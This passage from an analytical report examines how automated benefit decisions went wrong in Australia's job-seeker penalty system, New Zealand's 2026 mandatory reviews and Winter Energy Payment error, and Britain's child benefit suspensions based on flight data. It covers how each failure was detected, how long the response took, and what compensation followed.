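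DEWR said it had also consulted other bodies, including the Attorney-General's Department, but supplied no evidence of this. The Ombudsman pointed out that outside agencies would not have known about the automation unless DEWR told them. He accepted that the bill was large and the timetable tight, but thought these pressures made Services Australia's question more valuable.

### What the quality checks compared

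Officials wrote guidance and "business rules" to apply the law, programmers turned the rules into code, and the code and the officers together produced decisions about job seekers. The agencies mostly checked the code and the decisions, and assumed that the guidance and rules still matched the law.

| Check | What it was suited to finding | Why it missed this error |
|---|---|---|
| DEWR's reviews of demerits and compliance histories | Failures that providers had recorded wrongly | The demerits could be correct and the cancellation still unlawful |
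| DEWR's software tests before each release | Code that departed from the business rules | The rules themselves did not reflect the amendment |
| Services Australia's quality checks on decisions | Decisions without support in law or policy | The agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful |
| Services Australia's team for serious incidents | Severe harm linked to poor administration | The cancellations looked like normal administration |

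Services Australia also had to provide case studies of its penalty decisions when DEWR asked for them, but the Ombudsman doubted that these would have helped either.

A quality officer could have checked all 985 files and passed every one. Each recorded three failures and showed that a colleague had considered the excuse and rejected it, and every step matched the guidance. Random audits can reveal hidden errors in other settings, but they would have missed this one because the checklist contained the same mistake as the software.

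The checks could detect faults that broke the agencies' own rules. In February 2024, routine assurance work revealed that a software fix was keeping people in the Penalty Zone after DEWR had removed a demerit. The fault affected 73 people. Repairs could be slow, however. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff had identified an earlier error that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, but DEWR did not release a fix until the second half of 2023. That error and a related one affected 1,165 people.

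Job seekers were also badly placed to report the problem. Someone who had failed three times and received a cancellation letter would have had to know that an official was supposed to make one more decision. The Ombudsman later found that Services Australia's letters did not explain penalty decisions well enough.

### Ten months from discovery to pause

DEWR discovered the problem more or less by accident. On 11 September 2023, it met the Australian Government Solicitor, a legal service for federal agencies, about a related matter. The lawyers mentioned that the computer system might be imposing penalties in a way the amended section did not allow. DEWR's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Investigation into the Targeted Compliance Framework Draft report 1* (2025), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law, includes a chronology of what followed.

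DEWR drafted a request for formal advice within a week, but wanted comments from Services Australia before sending it, and Services Australia wanted to meet the lawyers. DEWR sent the request on 20 October and asked for an answer by 3 November. The lawyers postponed their draft to mid-November, then to December, and then into the new year. It arrived on 25 March 2024. DEWR replied with comments and further facts, and in late May the lawyers said they needed to reconsider as a result.

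On 1 July the lawyers told DEWR's head, Natalie James, what they were likely to conclude. They put this in writing on 3 July and withdrew the March draft. James paused the cancellations the next day, and the final advice followed on 23 September.

The Ombudsman thought DEWR knew enough to stop in March. He wrote that by continuing, it appeared to have passed the risk of being wrong on to job seekers. James replied that she did not have advice based on all the relevant facts until July. She said the department had treated the question urgently, but the lawyers had found it difficult to establish how decisions were made because the system was convoluted. She regretted that the delay had affected more people.

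The chronology supports James on some points. Her staff chased the lawyers repeatedly, and the March draft did need reconsideration. But DEWR did not need certainty to pause the cancellations, and James herself acted on preliminary views almost three months before the final advice. If the lawyers had then decided that the cancellations were lawful, DEWR could have resumed them, and some people would have kept a benefit for longer than they should have. Because the cancellations continued, people lost four weeks' income. If the 985 cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 360 would have come after the lawyers' first remark, and about 120 after the March draft.

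The split between detection and response time depends on when James learned of the problem. The chronology first mentions her on 20 June 2024, in an entry about rescheduling a meeting, but it covers dealings with the lawyers and Services Australia, not internal briefings, so she may have known earlier. Detection took about 26 months and the response about two weeks if she first heard in June. If officials at the September 2023 meeting could have stopped the cancellations, detection took 17 months and the response almost ten months.

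DEWR did not announce the pause. Its staff briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, the department added a note to its published statistics the next day, and James formally notified the Ombudsman on 4 December, five months after her decision. The Ombudsman said DEWR should have told him in July, partly because his office handles complaints from the people affected.

### Forty-five more cancellations

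In September 2024, DEWR found a fault in a different type of cancellation. A person whose payment was suspended had four weeks to get back in touch with their provider, but the software started counting too early and cut this period by two days. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September, but the system cancelled the payments of 45 more people between October and December.

DEWR attributed this to errors in its internal processes. Deloitte, a consultancy DEWR had hired to examine the framework, concluded that the framework had too few controls to stop the software from acting against a pause. In its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte therefore urged DEWR to block cancellation messages to Services Australia's computers whenever a pause was in force. According to the Ombudsman's second report, DEWR was still enforcing its pause manually in December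 2025.

The 45 may be a small part of a larger problem with this type of cancellation. The Ombudsman was aware of concerns that the problem had affected other job seekers, and cited a September 2025 Guardian article about an outside analysis that put the number of illegal cancellations above 300,000. The Ombudsman did not make a finding on that figure.

### A legal safeguard left in draft

The 2022 act that introduced the discretion also required the head of DEWR to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for digital employment services. The framework had to cover natural justice, human rights, privacy, accessibility, transparency and freedom from bias. The government added this requirement to the bill in response to concerns about automation, but the act set no deadline for making the framework.

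DEWR drafted the rules and consulted on them in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scandal over automated benefit decisions, reported in July 2023, James put these protections on hold so that they would match the government's wider work on automated decisions. A parliamentary committee called for the framework that November, but it still did not exist when the Ombudsman reported in August 2025. He thought DEWR should have made the rules and revised them later if necessary.

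It is less clear that the framework would have prevented the error. The draft called for reasonable steps to assure quality in the design of automated processes, and the Ombudsman believed better safeguards of this kind could have reduced the risk. But DEWR told him the draft mostly put existing protections into law. If so, making the draft binding might have entrenched the checks that had missed the error.

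DEWR accepted all seven of the Ombudsman's recommendations. In its reply, printed in his report, the department conceded that neither the original design nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software, and that responsibility for checking was split between legal, policy and operational teams. It promised new consultation on the Digital Protections Framework once other reviews had finished. Services Australia accepted the five recommendations that concerned it. The two agencies agreed to write a protocol on who must consider automation when a law changes, and to train staff who make or design decisions.

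### Tracing the software back to the law

DEWR had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check whether the system matched the law and policy. Deloitte interviewed officials, assessed 370 business rules and examined more than 10,000 lines of code. According to DEWR's summary of the findings for its minister, only 23% of the rules were fully mapped to legislation. The rest were not necessarily unlawful, but nobody had a complete record of which legal provision each one carried out. Without that record, when "must" becomes "may" in the law, a lawyer cannot look up which parts of the software need to change.

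Deloitte found no sign that the software had ever included a way to exercise discretion. For years, programmers had also written fixes directly into the code instead of updating the rules that were supposed to control it. This left thousands of lines of duplicate or conflicting code, and any further change could have unexpected effects.

DEWR had attributed three earlier incidents to "IT defects". Deloitte thought the term was wrong for two of them, because the software had done what its designers specified in 2018, and the designers had misunderstood the policy. This suggested that the software was less suitable for deciding penalties than DEWR's explanation implied, even though it ran more reliably.

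Deloitte said it could not provide assurance that the framework complied with the law and policy. It still advised against suspending the whole framework, because known IT defects had affected only 1,326 people over five years, in a system handling more than 640,000 cases a month. It put the detected error rate below 0.01%.

That figure is not much use for judging the penalties, because it counts only faults that DEWR had already found and most of the cases in its denominator were never close to a penalty. It also leaves out the 964 people whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, since Deloitte's brief excluded the legality of individual decisions. The error rate for cancellations after a third failure was 100% between April 2022 and July 2024.

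### The review's own errors

DEWR received Deloitte's final report on 4 July 2025 and published it on 14 August, later saying it had needed the time to consider the contents carefully. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found false references in the report. According to Accounting Times, he noticed more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, and Paul Karp of the Australian Financial Review broke the story. Karp sent DEWR questions about the references within two weeks of publication. DEWR passed the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day.

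Deloitte reissued the report with corrected citations, dated 26 September. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to deal with "traceability and documentation gaps". DEWR held the licence for the tool and hosted it on its own cloud account. Rudge told the press that the disclosure confirmed his suspicion that AI had invented the references, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). He is very likely right, as language models often produce convincing references to works that do not exist, and some such references have ended up in court orders. But Deloitte's disclosure does not establish which errors came from the tool.

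In a letter of apology to James, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. According to DEWR, the firm also acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR asked it to repay the final A$97,587 instalment of a A$439,142 contract. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a second round of corrections on 3 February 2026.

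Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025) states that the corrections do not affect its findings. This is easy to accept for the missing discretion, because the Ombudsman reached the same conclusion independently and DEWR has admitted it. The 23% figure deserves more caution because it depends on Deloitte's own mapping of rules to law, and the firm said it had used the AI tool for "traceability".

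### Compensation and the continuing pause

DEWR did not contact the affected job seekers about compensation until 5 June 2025, eleven months after the pause. Services Australia had sent at least one misleading letter before then, on 7 February 2025. It warned that the recipient's payment might be cancelled after another failure, although James had stopped such cancellations in July 2024.

By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair. People DEWR refused had to supply more evidence about events up to three years earlier, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not explain the original cancellation. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR help people describe all their losses before it decided what to pay. In DEWR's *Secretary's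 statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), James accepted the recommendations that concerned her department.

James has said she will not restart cancellations until DEWR can clearly show that the decisions comply with the law. In January 2026, The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report linking stigma against welfare* (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million for the framework, mainly to fund human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances, but also to fix known faults.

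Those officials will need better information than their predecessors had. The Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia's interviews and found that providers' notes on job seekers were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet their requirements rested on information the person had only just disclosed. The outcome depended heavily on whether job seekers could explain private difficulties to an official they had never met.

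## New Zealand benefit reviews in 2026: a staff warning and a backlog

The Australian penalty software kept applying an old rule after Parliament had changed it. In 2026, software at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) applied a new law as written, but officials had forgotten to include an exemption, so 16,270 pensioners lost a winter heating payment that the ministry had meant them to keep. The same law created far more paperwork than MSD had planned for, and MSD suspended payments to thousands of people because it had not yet processed the forms they had sent in.

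MSD examined both failures in an internal review, *Winter Energy Payments and Confirming your Circumstances*, which it released on 10 September 2026. An MSD general manager wrote the review and an independent director checked it, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article that quotes from the review.

### What happens when a review is not completed

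MSD could previously choose whether to check that people still qualified for a benefit, according to the explanatory note to the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill*. Since 2 March 2026, the *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025* has required MSD to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. About 330,000 people a year have to complete a review, including carers, disabled people, and pensioners who receive extra help with housing or disability costs.

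MSD's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) describes using software to start the review and to stop the payment if the person does not respond in time. The ministry hoped that automating routine work would free its staff to help people find jobs. Staff still had to assess many of the replies, particularly when someone's circumstances had changed.

An unanswered review therefore leads to a suspension without an official deciding on one. People who replied on time could also lose payments if the ministry was late in processing their replies. An MSD manager quoted in *What's going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026) said that staff had not fully processed some responses "before their expiry date", and that some of these people lost payments despite having supplied the information.

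### From 30 April to 13 August

The Winter Energy Payment helps people heat their homes. It pays NZ$20.46 a week to a single person and NZ$31.82 to a couple or someone with children, and pensioners receive it without a means test. MSD's software grants it automatically. In its impact statement, the ministry estimated that granting the payments by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks.

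MSD wanted pensioners to keep the winter payment even if they failed to return a review form about their other assistance. Officials assumed the new law would not affect the payment, so nobody wrote in an exemption. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* adds that nobody had obtained an explicit decision on this either. When a pensioner with a Disability Allowance missed the deadline, for example, the software suspended both the allowance and the winter payment.

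The season's payments began on 28 April. On 30 April, an MSD staff member asked why people under review were losing theirs. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first question.

In June, the office of the Labour leader, Chris Hipkins, emailed one of the questions to MSD under the subject line "Winter Energy Payment threatened to be stopped?" and copied in the minister, Louise Upston. Upston told The Post that she had never seen the email, Oliver reports. Her office had followed its standard process for a message that asked MSD, not the minister, for a response. That may be a sensible way to handle a minister's email, but it left the question with MSD, which was already giving the wrong answer.

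On 29 May, Parliament passed another law allowing MSD to automate more benefit decisions, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). The first staff question had come a month earlier and would have been useful evidence for that debate.

Senior leaders acted quickly once they knew. On 17 August, Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update* reported that MSD had restarted the payments and corrected the amounts. Detection took 107 days from the first payments, and the response took no more than four days for most of those affected. Almost all of the delay was in getting the news to senior leaders, whereas Robodebt had continued for years after the head of the department received warnings. In Britain the year before, phone calls had exposed an error in child benefit faster.

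The most MSD owed to any pensioner on the single rate was NZ$301.06, almost 15 weeks of payments. If the question asked on 30 April had reached senior leaders that day, and they had responded as quickly as they did in August, nobody on that rate would have lost more than about NZ$20.

MSD first counted 14,862 affected pensioners, then found two groups it had missed, bringing the total to 16,270. One group was 588 people who had received a review form even though MSD had already suspended their extra assistance for another reason. Automatic monitoring of the total number of winter payments might not have revealed the problem. More than 900,000 people received the payment in 2022, so the suspensions would have reduced a total of that size by less than 2%.

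### "Working as intended"

MSD kept replying that the system was working as the law required. News Wire reports that the review found this "technically correct". The law required suspension and made no exception for pensioners' winter payments.

The reply answered only part of the question. A help desk can check whether a suspension follows the rules, but only the people responsible for the policy could say whether they meant the rules to have this effect. Because the reply was accurate, nobody had an obvious reason to ask them. The phrase "working as intended", which Waatea News uses for these replies, does not distinguish between what the software was supposed to do and what the policy was supposed to achieve.

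Staff who received a correct explanation had nothing left to escalate, and MSD treated the cases individually instead of looking for what they had in common. Each reply may also have made the next one easier to give, because MSD then had a standard explanation that nobody had shown to be false.

Formal appeals would probably not have helped. A pensioner could have argued that the suspension was unfair, but an appeal body that applied the law as written would have had to side with MSD. The ministry's standard for automated decisions already required a contact point for questions and a way to challenge results, but both deal with one person's case at a time.

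When several unrelated people asked the same question, the ministry could have sent it to the policy team, even if the help desk already had a correct answer. This would have produced many false alarms, because people often question rules that are harsh on purpose. But the policy team could have settled this question quickly by saying that they had not meant pensioners to lose the payment.

### How the backlog grew

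MSD's second failure was overload. It expected most people to complete the review online and about a third of reviews to need staff. Only about 46% of the forms came back digitally, and about 80% of reviews needed staff, about 2.4 times as many as the ministry had planned for.

The number of hours probably exceeded the plan by even more. Many more people than expected had changes to report, so staff had to spend longer on each return, according to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026).

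The shortage of online forms was only part of the problem. Paper forms made up 54% of the total. Even if all of them needed staff, the other 26 percentage points of forms needing staff must have been digital, which is more than half of the digital forms (26 out of every 46). Persuading everyone to go online would have helped, but the forecast would probably still have been much too low.

A backlog grows by the difference between the work that arrives and the work that staff can complete:

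growth in backlog per week = arrivals per week − capacity per week

Suppose 3,000 forms come back each week and the office has enough staff to process 1,000, because it expected a third of the forms to need staff. If 2,400 need staff, the backlog grows by 1,400 a week. These volumes are invented, but the proportions come from MSD.

| End of week | Forms needing staff so far | Forms processed so far | Backlog | Wait for a form arriving now |
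|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1.4 weeks |
| 4 | 9,600 | 4,000 | 5,600 | 5.6 weeks |
| 10 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 14 weeks |

Someone who returns a form at the end of week four, a month before the deadline, will still miss it, because the office will not reach the form for more than five weeks. By then the software will have suspended the payment. MSD's own queue probably grew more slowly than in this example, since managers can move staff and some people never reply. But the example shows how a deadline that seems generous in the first week can become impossible to meet by the end of week four.

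The backlog then created more work, because people whose payments stop call to ask why. The staff who answer may be the ones who would otherwise process forms. If these calls take up a fifth of staff time in the example, capacity falls from 1,000 forms a week to 800, and the backlog grows by 1,600 a week instead of 1,400.

A computer fault made this worse. After a routine software patch, MSD's online service failed to send some of the emails telling people they had new correspondence. Some people may not have known they had to act, and more people contacted the ministry directly. *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a statement by the Public Service Association, a trade union, instead attributes extra contacts to automatic emails warning people that their payments would stop. Both explanations could be true.

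Clearing a backlog takes more capacity than stopping its growth. The office in the example would have to process 2,400 forms a week to stop the backlog growing. It would have to process 3,800 a week, almost four times its original capacity, to clear the 14,000 forms left after week ten within another ten weeks. MSD put more resources into the work and cleared its backlog in mid-August.

The forecast was so far off that the error should have been visible in the first returns. If a third of forms needed staff, a random batch of 100 would contain about 33 such forms, and almost never 80. Early returns are not a random batch, because people with changes to report may reply sooner or later than others. Still, a result near 80 in the first weeks of March would have been a good reason to slow down the new reviews or postpone suspensions until staff had caught up. MSD could also have stopped the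 countdown to suspension as soon as a form arrived, which would have protected people who had replied, however long the queue became.

### Finding the people who lost money

MSD's reports did not show which suspensions the backlog had caused. That information was in individual client files, and in late August the ministry could not say how many people had missed payments or for how long.

In the week after the winter payment error became public, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon nevertheless told Parliament he was confident that nobody had lost a benefit payment because of processing delays. On 25 August, Upston first said no when asked whether anyone had, then said "possibly" after further questions. Two days later, RNZ reported that people had. Luxon apologised but maintained that his statement had been "correct at the time" (Crimp, 2026, *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss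 out*). He may have believed it, since he said he had only just found out. But the ministry's lack of a figure did not show that there were no losses, and the delays had already cost people money when he spoke.

To get one, staff went through about 51,000 client files individually. They found that the backlog had led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 people receiving supplementary assistance, with average arrears of NZ$140. The largest individual sum was close to NZ$3,000. Some suspensions ended before the next payment was due and cost the person nothing. The PSA's total of 14,450 adds the two groups together, but they overlap, so the true number is between 11,990 and 14,450.

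MSD paid about NZ$2.55 million in arrears but no compensation. According to the review, the law does not authorise compensation for a wrongly suspended benefit. People who had borrowed money or fallen behind on bills while they waited therefore received only their arrears.

### Job cuts and the four recommendations

The ministry blames the backlog on its forecast, while the PSA blames the government's job cuts at MSD. The PSA argues that the errors would not have happened without those cuts, which it puts at more than 700 roles, almost 10% of the workforce.

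The ministry is probably right about the main cause of the backlog. If the cuts had reduced processing staff by 10%, reversing them would raise capacity in the example from 1,000 forms a week to about 1,110, but the office needed to process 2,400. The cuts may still have made the backlog worse, because a ministry with spare staff can move them to a growing queue sooner. The cuts are a weaker explanation for the missing exemption, which came from an assumption that nobody checked.

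The opposition blames the government for rushing the law. In *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026), the Labour Party complains that the bill skipped the select committee stage, when members of the public can comment. The point is reasonable, although Labour made it in an attack on the government two months before an election. Groups representing pensioners might well have asked what would happen to the winter payment. MSD's chief executive, Debbie Power, accepted responsibility for the omission, saying it "was on us".

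The review makes four recommendations:

1. Change the law so that it explicitly protects the Winter Energy Payment.
2. Check more thoroughly that legislation and computer settings match the policy.
3. Monitor complaints, system problems and emerging risks after a change takes effect.
4. Improve workload forecasts and have someone independent challenge the assumptions.

MSD has promised to carry them out. It also expects the reviews to need less staff time in later years, because people's records will be more up to date. That is plausible, but it again depends on forecasting how many people will have changes to report, which MSD misjudged the first time.

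The third recommendation comes closest to addressing the 105-day delay, but its value depends on what the ministry counts. A monthly report of unresolved queries or successful complaints might not have revealed the winter payment problem, because staff had answered each person correctly. The report would also have to show how often people asked the same question.

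## British child benefit in 2025: phone calls that revealed the error

An institution can detect a failing process by counting calls from the public, even if nobody analyses what the callers say. In autumn 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because flight records suggested they had left the country. Most of them were still entitled to the money. In mid-October, as calls from claimants mounted, HMRC noticed a problem, and it stopped opening new cases at the end of the month.

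The most detailed account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The report's weekly figures make it possible to test how much sooner an alarm could have gone off.

### What flight records can show

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 it pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. If the family moves abroad without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated fraud and error in the benefit at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending. Unreported moves abroad are among the main causes.

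To find these families, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders. The Home Office matched them with its travel data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

The travel data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight. These details show that someone planned to travel, so a person who cancels or misses the flight can still appear to have left. Britain does not collect border-control data on departures that could correct this, and its arrivals data were not on the systems the Home Office used for sharing. The matching also covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry had no recorded return. Neither did someone who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove across the border.

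The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes two women whose child benefit HMRC stopped. One never boarded her plane because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. The other missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel records could only be a starting point for enquiries, and HMRC designed its 2024 pilot accordingly. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches from a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC removed a few for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They found continuing British employment in 527 cases and left those people alone.

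HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for evidence. It found 61% of them ineligible, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. Extending the pilot was projected to save about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually expects from such work.

Even this successful pilot stopped child benefit for 1,411 eligible claimants, almost two in five of those suspended. HMRC's assessment before the wider rollout described the effect on such claimants as a "small additional administrational burden". That fairly describes filling in a form, but claimants also lose the income until HMRC has read the form.

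### What changed after the pilot

When the rollout began in August 2025, HMRC had moved the PAYE check from the start of the enquiry to the end, after the suspension, the letter and the claimant's reply. The check could still prevent a wrong final decision, but no longer a wrong suspension.

HMRC also wrote a new letter for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there remain entitled to child benefit under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. The new letter had more than 70 questions and ran to 14 pages, up from six. HMRC did not test the letter before sending it to everyone whose trip was to one of these countries, whatever their nationality. HMRC thinks most claimants in the rollout received this version, but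 it cannot extract the number from its records.

Claimants also had to send three months of bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a summary from their doctor and return tickets, which anyone who had never taken the flight would not have.

The matching now went back five years instead of one, so it could flag a parent for an absence that ended before the child was born. HMRC had not planned the change, although the data-sharing agreement allowed it, and discovered it only after the rollout had started. The proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC could not tell from the totals that the period was different.

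Operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided on the other two changes at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the auditors that these staff had "felt empowered" to do so. They moved the PAYE check mainly because of staffing. HMRC had planned to use people experienced in tax credit compliance, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Deciding whether a PAYE record shows a real job in Britain takes some judgement, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave MPs a more general explanation in January 2026, saying that staff had moved the check "to streamline the process", according to the transcript in the Treasury Committee's *Work of HM Revenue and Customs* (2026).

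An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for the exercise and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of these decisions. The workshop's participants worked out how to run enquiries with inexperienced people, but someone responsible for the whole exercise could have considered running fewer enquiries.

HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated system, decided whether to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. But the procedure was to suspend payments as soon as an enquiry opened, and staff no longer had the employment record that would have shown them when not to. Their involvement gave claimants little protection because they had almost no evidence except the match.

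### Why the approving board did not know

A board of officials and outside experts, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, reviews this kind of data sharing. HMRC presented the pilot's results to it in April 2025, held the workshop in May, and asked the board in June to support a wider rollout. Final approval followed in July. During this process, HMRC never mentioned that it was about to drop the initial employment check.

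During the pilot, HMRC had to report variations in method that might affect individuals, such as changes to letters or suspensions, but it did not have to report changes it made afterwards. The board's remit covered the legality and security of the data transfer, and HMRC regarded the PAYE check as an internal matter that arose after the transfer. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. It has since introduced an annual check in which departments must declare such changes.

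HMRC kept to this division even after the failure became public. In mid-November, it told the Cabinet Office that the data exchange "continues to work as expected and agreed", according to an internal report obtained by The Detail. This was accurate about the exchange itself, since the Home Office was supplying the matches it had promised, but the problem was how HMRC used them. The board had approved the sharing based on a pilot in which experienced staff filtered the matches, and the rollout did not follow the same process.

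### The weekly calls as an alarm

HMRC opened between 200 and 450 enquiries a week in August and early September. In the week of 20 October it opened 5,240, more than in the ten-month pilot. The National Audit Office compared the calls HMRC handled each week with the number of enquiries open at the time.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Open enquiries | Calls | Calls as share of open enquiries |
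|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
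| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

The share jumped from 8% to 13% in the week of 29 September. HMRC opened about 14,600 more enquiries after that week. About 370 of them, opened at the end of October, did not begin with a suspension. If managers had seen the figure on Monday 6 October and stopped the suspensions that day, they would have avoided roughly 14,200 of them. About 8,400 of these affected eligible people, assuming the same proportion as in the whole rollout.

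If HMRC had agreed in advance to stop and investigate when calls reached a certain level, the result would have depended heavily on the rule it chose.

| Rule | First week that meets it | Enquiries opened after that week |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reach 10% of open enquiries | 11 August | 23,200 |
| Calls reach 10%, with at least 500 calls | 29 September | 14,600 |
| Calls reach 10% two weeks in a row | 6 October | 10,600 |
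| Calls reach 15% | 27 October | 0 |

The simplest rule looks best, but it raises an alert in August on only 85 calls in a week, when the exercise was tiny. The alert would have been correct in one sense, because the employment check was already missing, although nobody could have learned this from the calls. People ring when their benefit stops, whether or not the decision is right, and with so few calls, a few extra callers can push the share over the threshold. A minimum of 500 calls removes the August alert, but it is easy to choose that number after seeing the table.

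A more basic weakness of the measure is that people call after they receive a letter, so a burst of new enquiries first lowers the share and then raises it a week or two later. This is probably why the share fell to 4% in mid-September, and some of the later rise may have been the calls catching up. Dividing each week's calls by the previous week's new enquiries gives 45% for the week of 29 September and 62% for the week of 8 September, so the alarming week looks ordinary. HMRC had expected more calls as it expanded, and a manager who saw 13% could have taken it as confirmation.

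An alert like this therefore justifies checking some cases but does not prove a fault. In August, without waiting for anyone to call, HMRC could have had an experienced officer take 100 open enquiries at random and do the PAYE check that the new process had postponed. The officer would have found about 22 people with evidence of a job in Britain, since a simplified check that HMRC eventually ran on all the cases cleared 22% of them. HMRC could also have estimated the number of needless suspensions beforehand. The PAYE check had removed about 13% of the matches investigated in the pilot, and the same rate in the rollout would have meant about 3,000 needless suspensions.

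HMRC took about eleven weeks from the first suspensions to see the need to act, roughly a month less than New Zealand's ministry took with its winter payment. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible for HMRC, states that HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October and told Treasury ministers in late October. HMRC's busiest week for new enquiries fell between those dates. Pausing new enquiries by 20 October would have spared about 5,600 people a suspension.

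### Measures that showed no problem

HMRC tracked how many claims turned out to be compliant or non-compliant and how much money the exercise had saved. These figures described the results of finished enquiries, but the harm began on the first day of an enquiry. They also did not show whether a family had gone without benefit for six weeks before getting it back, because HMRC would record that claim as compliant.

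Complaints did not reveal the problem either. HMRC counted them for child benefit as a whole and saw no increase. The 23,794 suspended claimants were about 0.3% of all those receiving the benefit, so their complaints could easily go unnoticed in the total. Many people would also phone before making a formal complaint, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout by February 2026.

HMRC has cited the low number of complaints, and the £3,200 in compensation it had paid to 51 people by April 2026, as signs that claimants' experience was not so bad. But HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and says that payments depend largely on complaints, so the total, like a count of appeals, largely misses people who did not come forward. The time eligible people waited for their money would have been a better measure, but HMRC could not give the auditors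 an average.

### From 4% to 39% ineligible

Official figures on the rollout changed so much over nine months that critics and HMRC could both cite numbers that supported their case. By April 2026, according to the National Audit Office, 59% of the suspended claimants had turned out to be eligible and 38% ineligible, with 3% unresolved. The eligible group numbered 14,156 people. HMRC confirmed 8,829 of them as eligible after an enquiry and cleared the other 5,327 through the late PAYE check. Some press reports put the total at just over 8,000, which leaves out those cleared through the PAYE check.

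In January 2026, Marks had told the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise HMRC, that 17,048 people (71%) were eligible as of the end of December and that only about 5% were confirmed as non-compliant. The Detail reported a similar figure of 4.3%. Marks warned the committee that the non-compliant share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, which it did. Eligible people had a strong reason to phone, and HMRC could close their cases quickly. People who had emigrated often did not answer, so HMRC had to wait before ending their claims. It closed most of the ineligible cases in January and February, and the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later.

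The January figures were also wrong. HMRC corrected its data after further quality assurance, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). In a later letter to the committee, Marks (2026) put the number confirmed as eligible by the end of December at 12,800, not 17,048. Most of the difference is cases that the new table counts as still open.

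HMRC's own forecast was no more reliable. In its November report to the Cabinet Office, HMRC still predicted that 64% of cases would prove ineligible, while critics were quoting single-figure percentages.

The final split between eligible and ineligible claimants is an imperfect measure of the flight data's accuracy. To clear the cases quickly, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the auditors think this probably made it easier for some ineligible claimants to keep the benefit. But HMRC also treated a failure to reply as evidence that someone had left the UK, so some people counted as ineligible may have been eligible. The number of ineligible claimants fell from 9,600 in March 2026 to 9,300 in July as people asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

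### HMRC's defence

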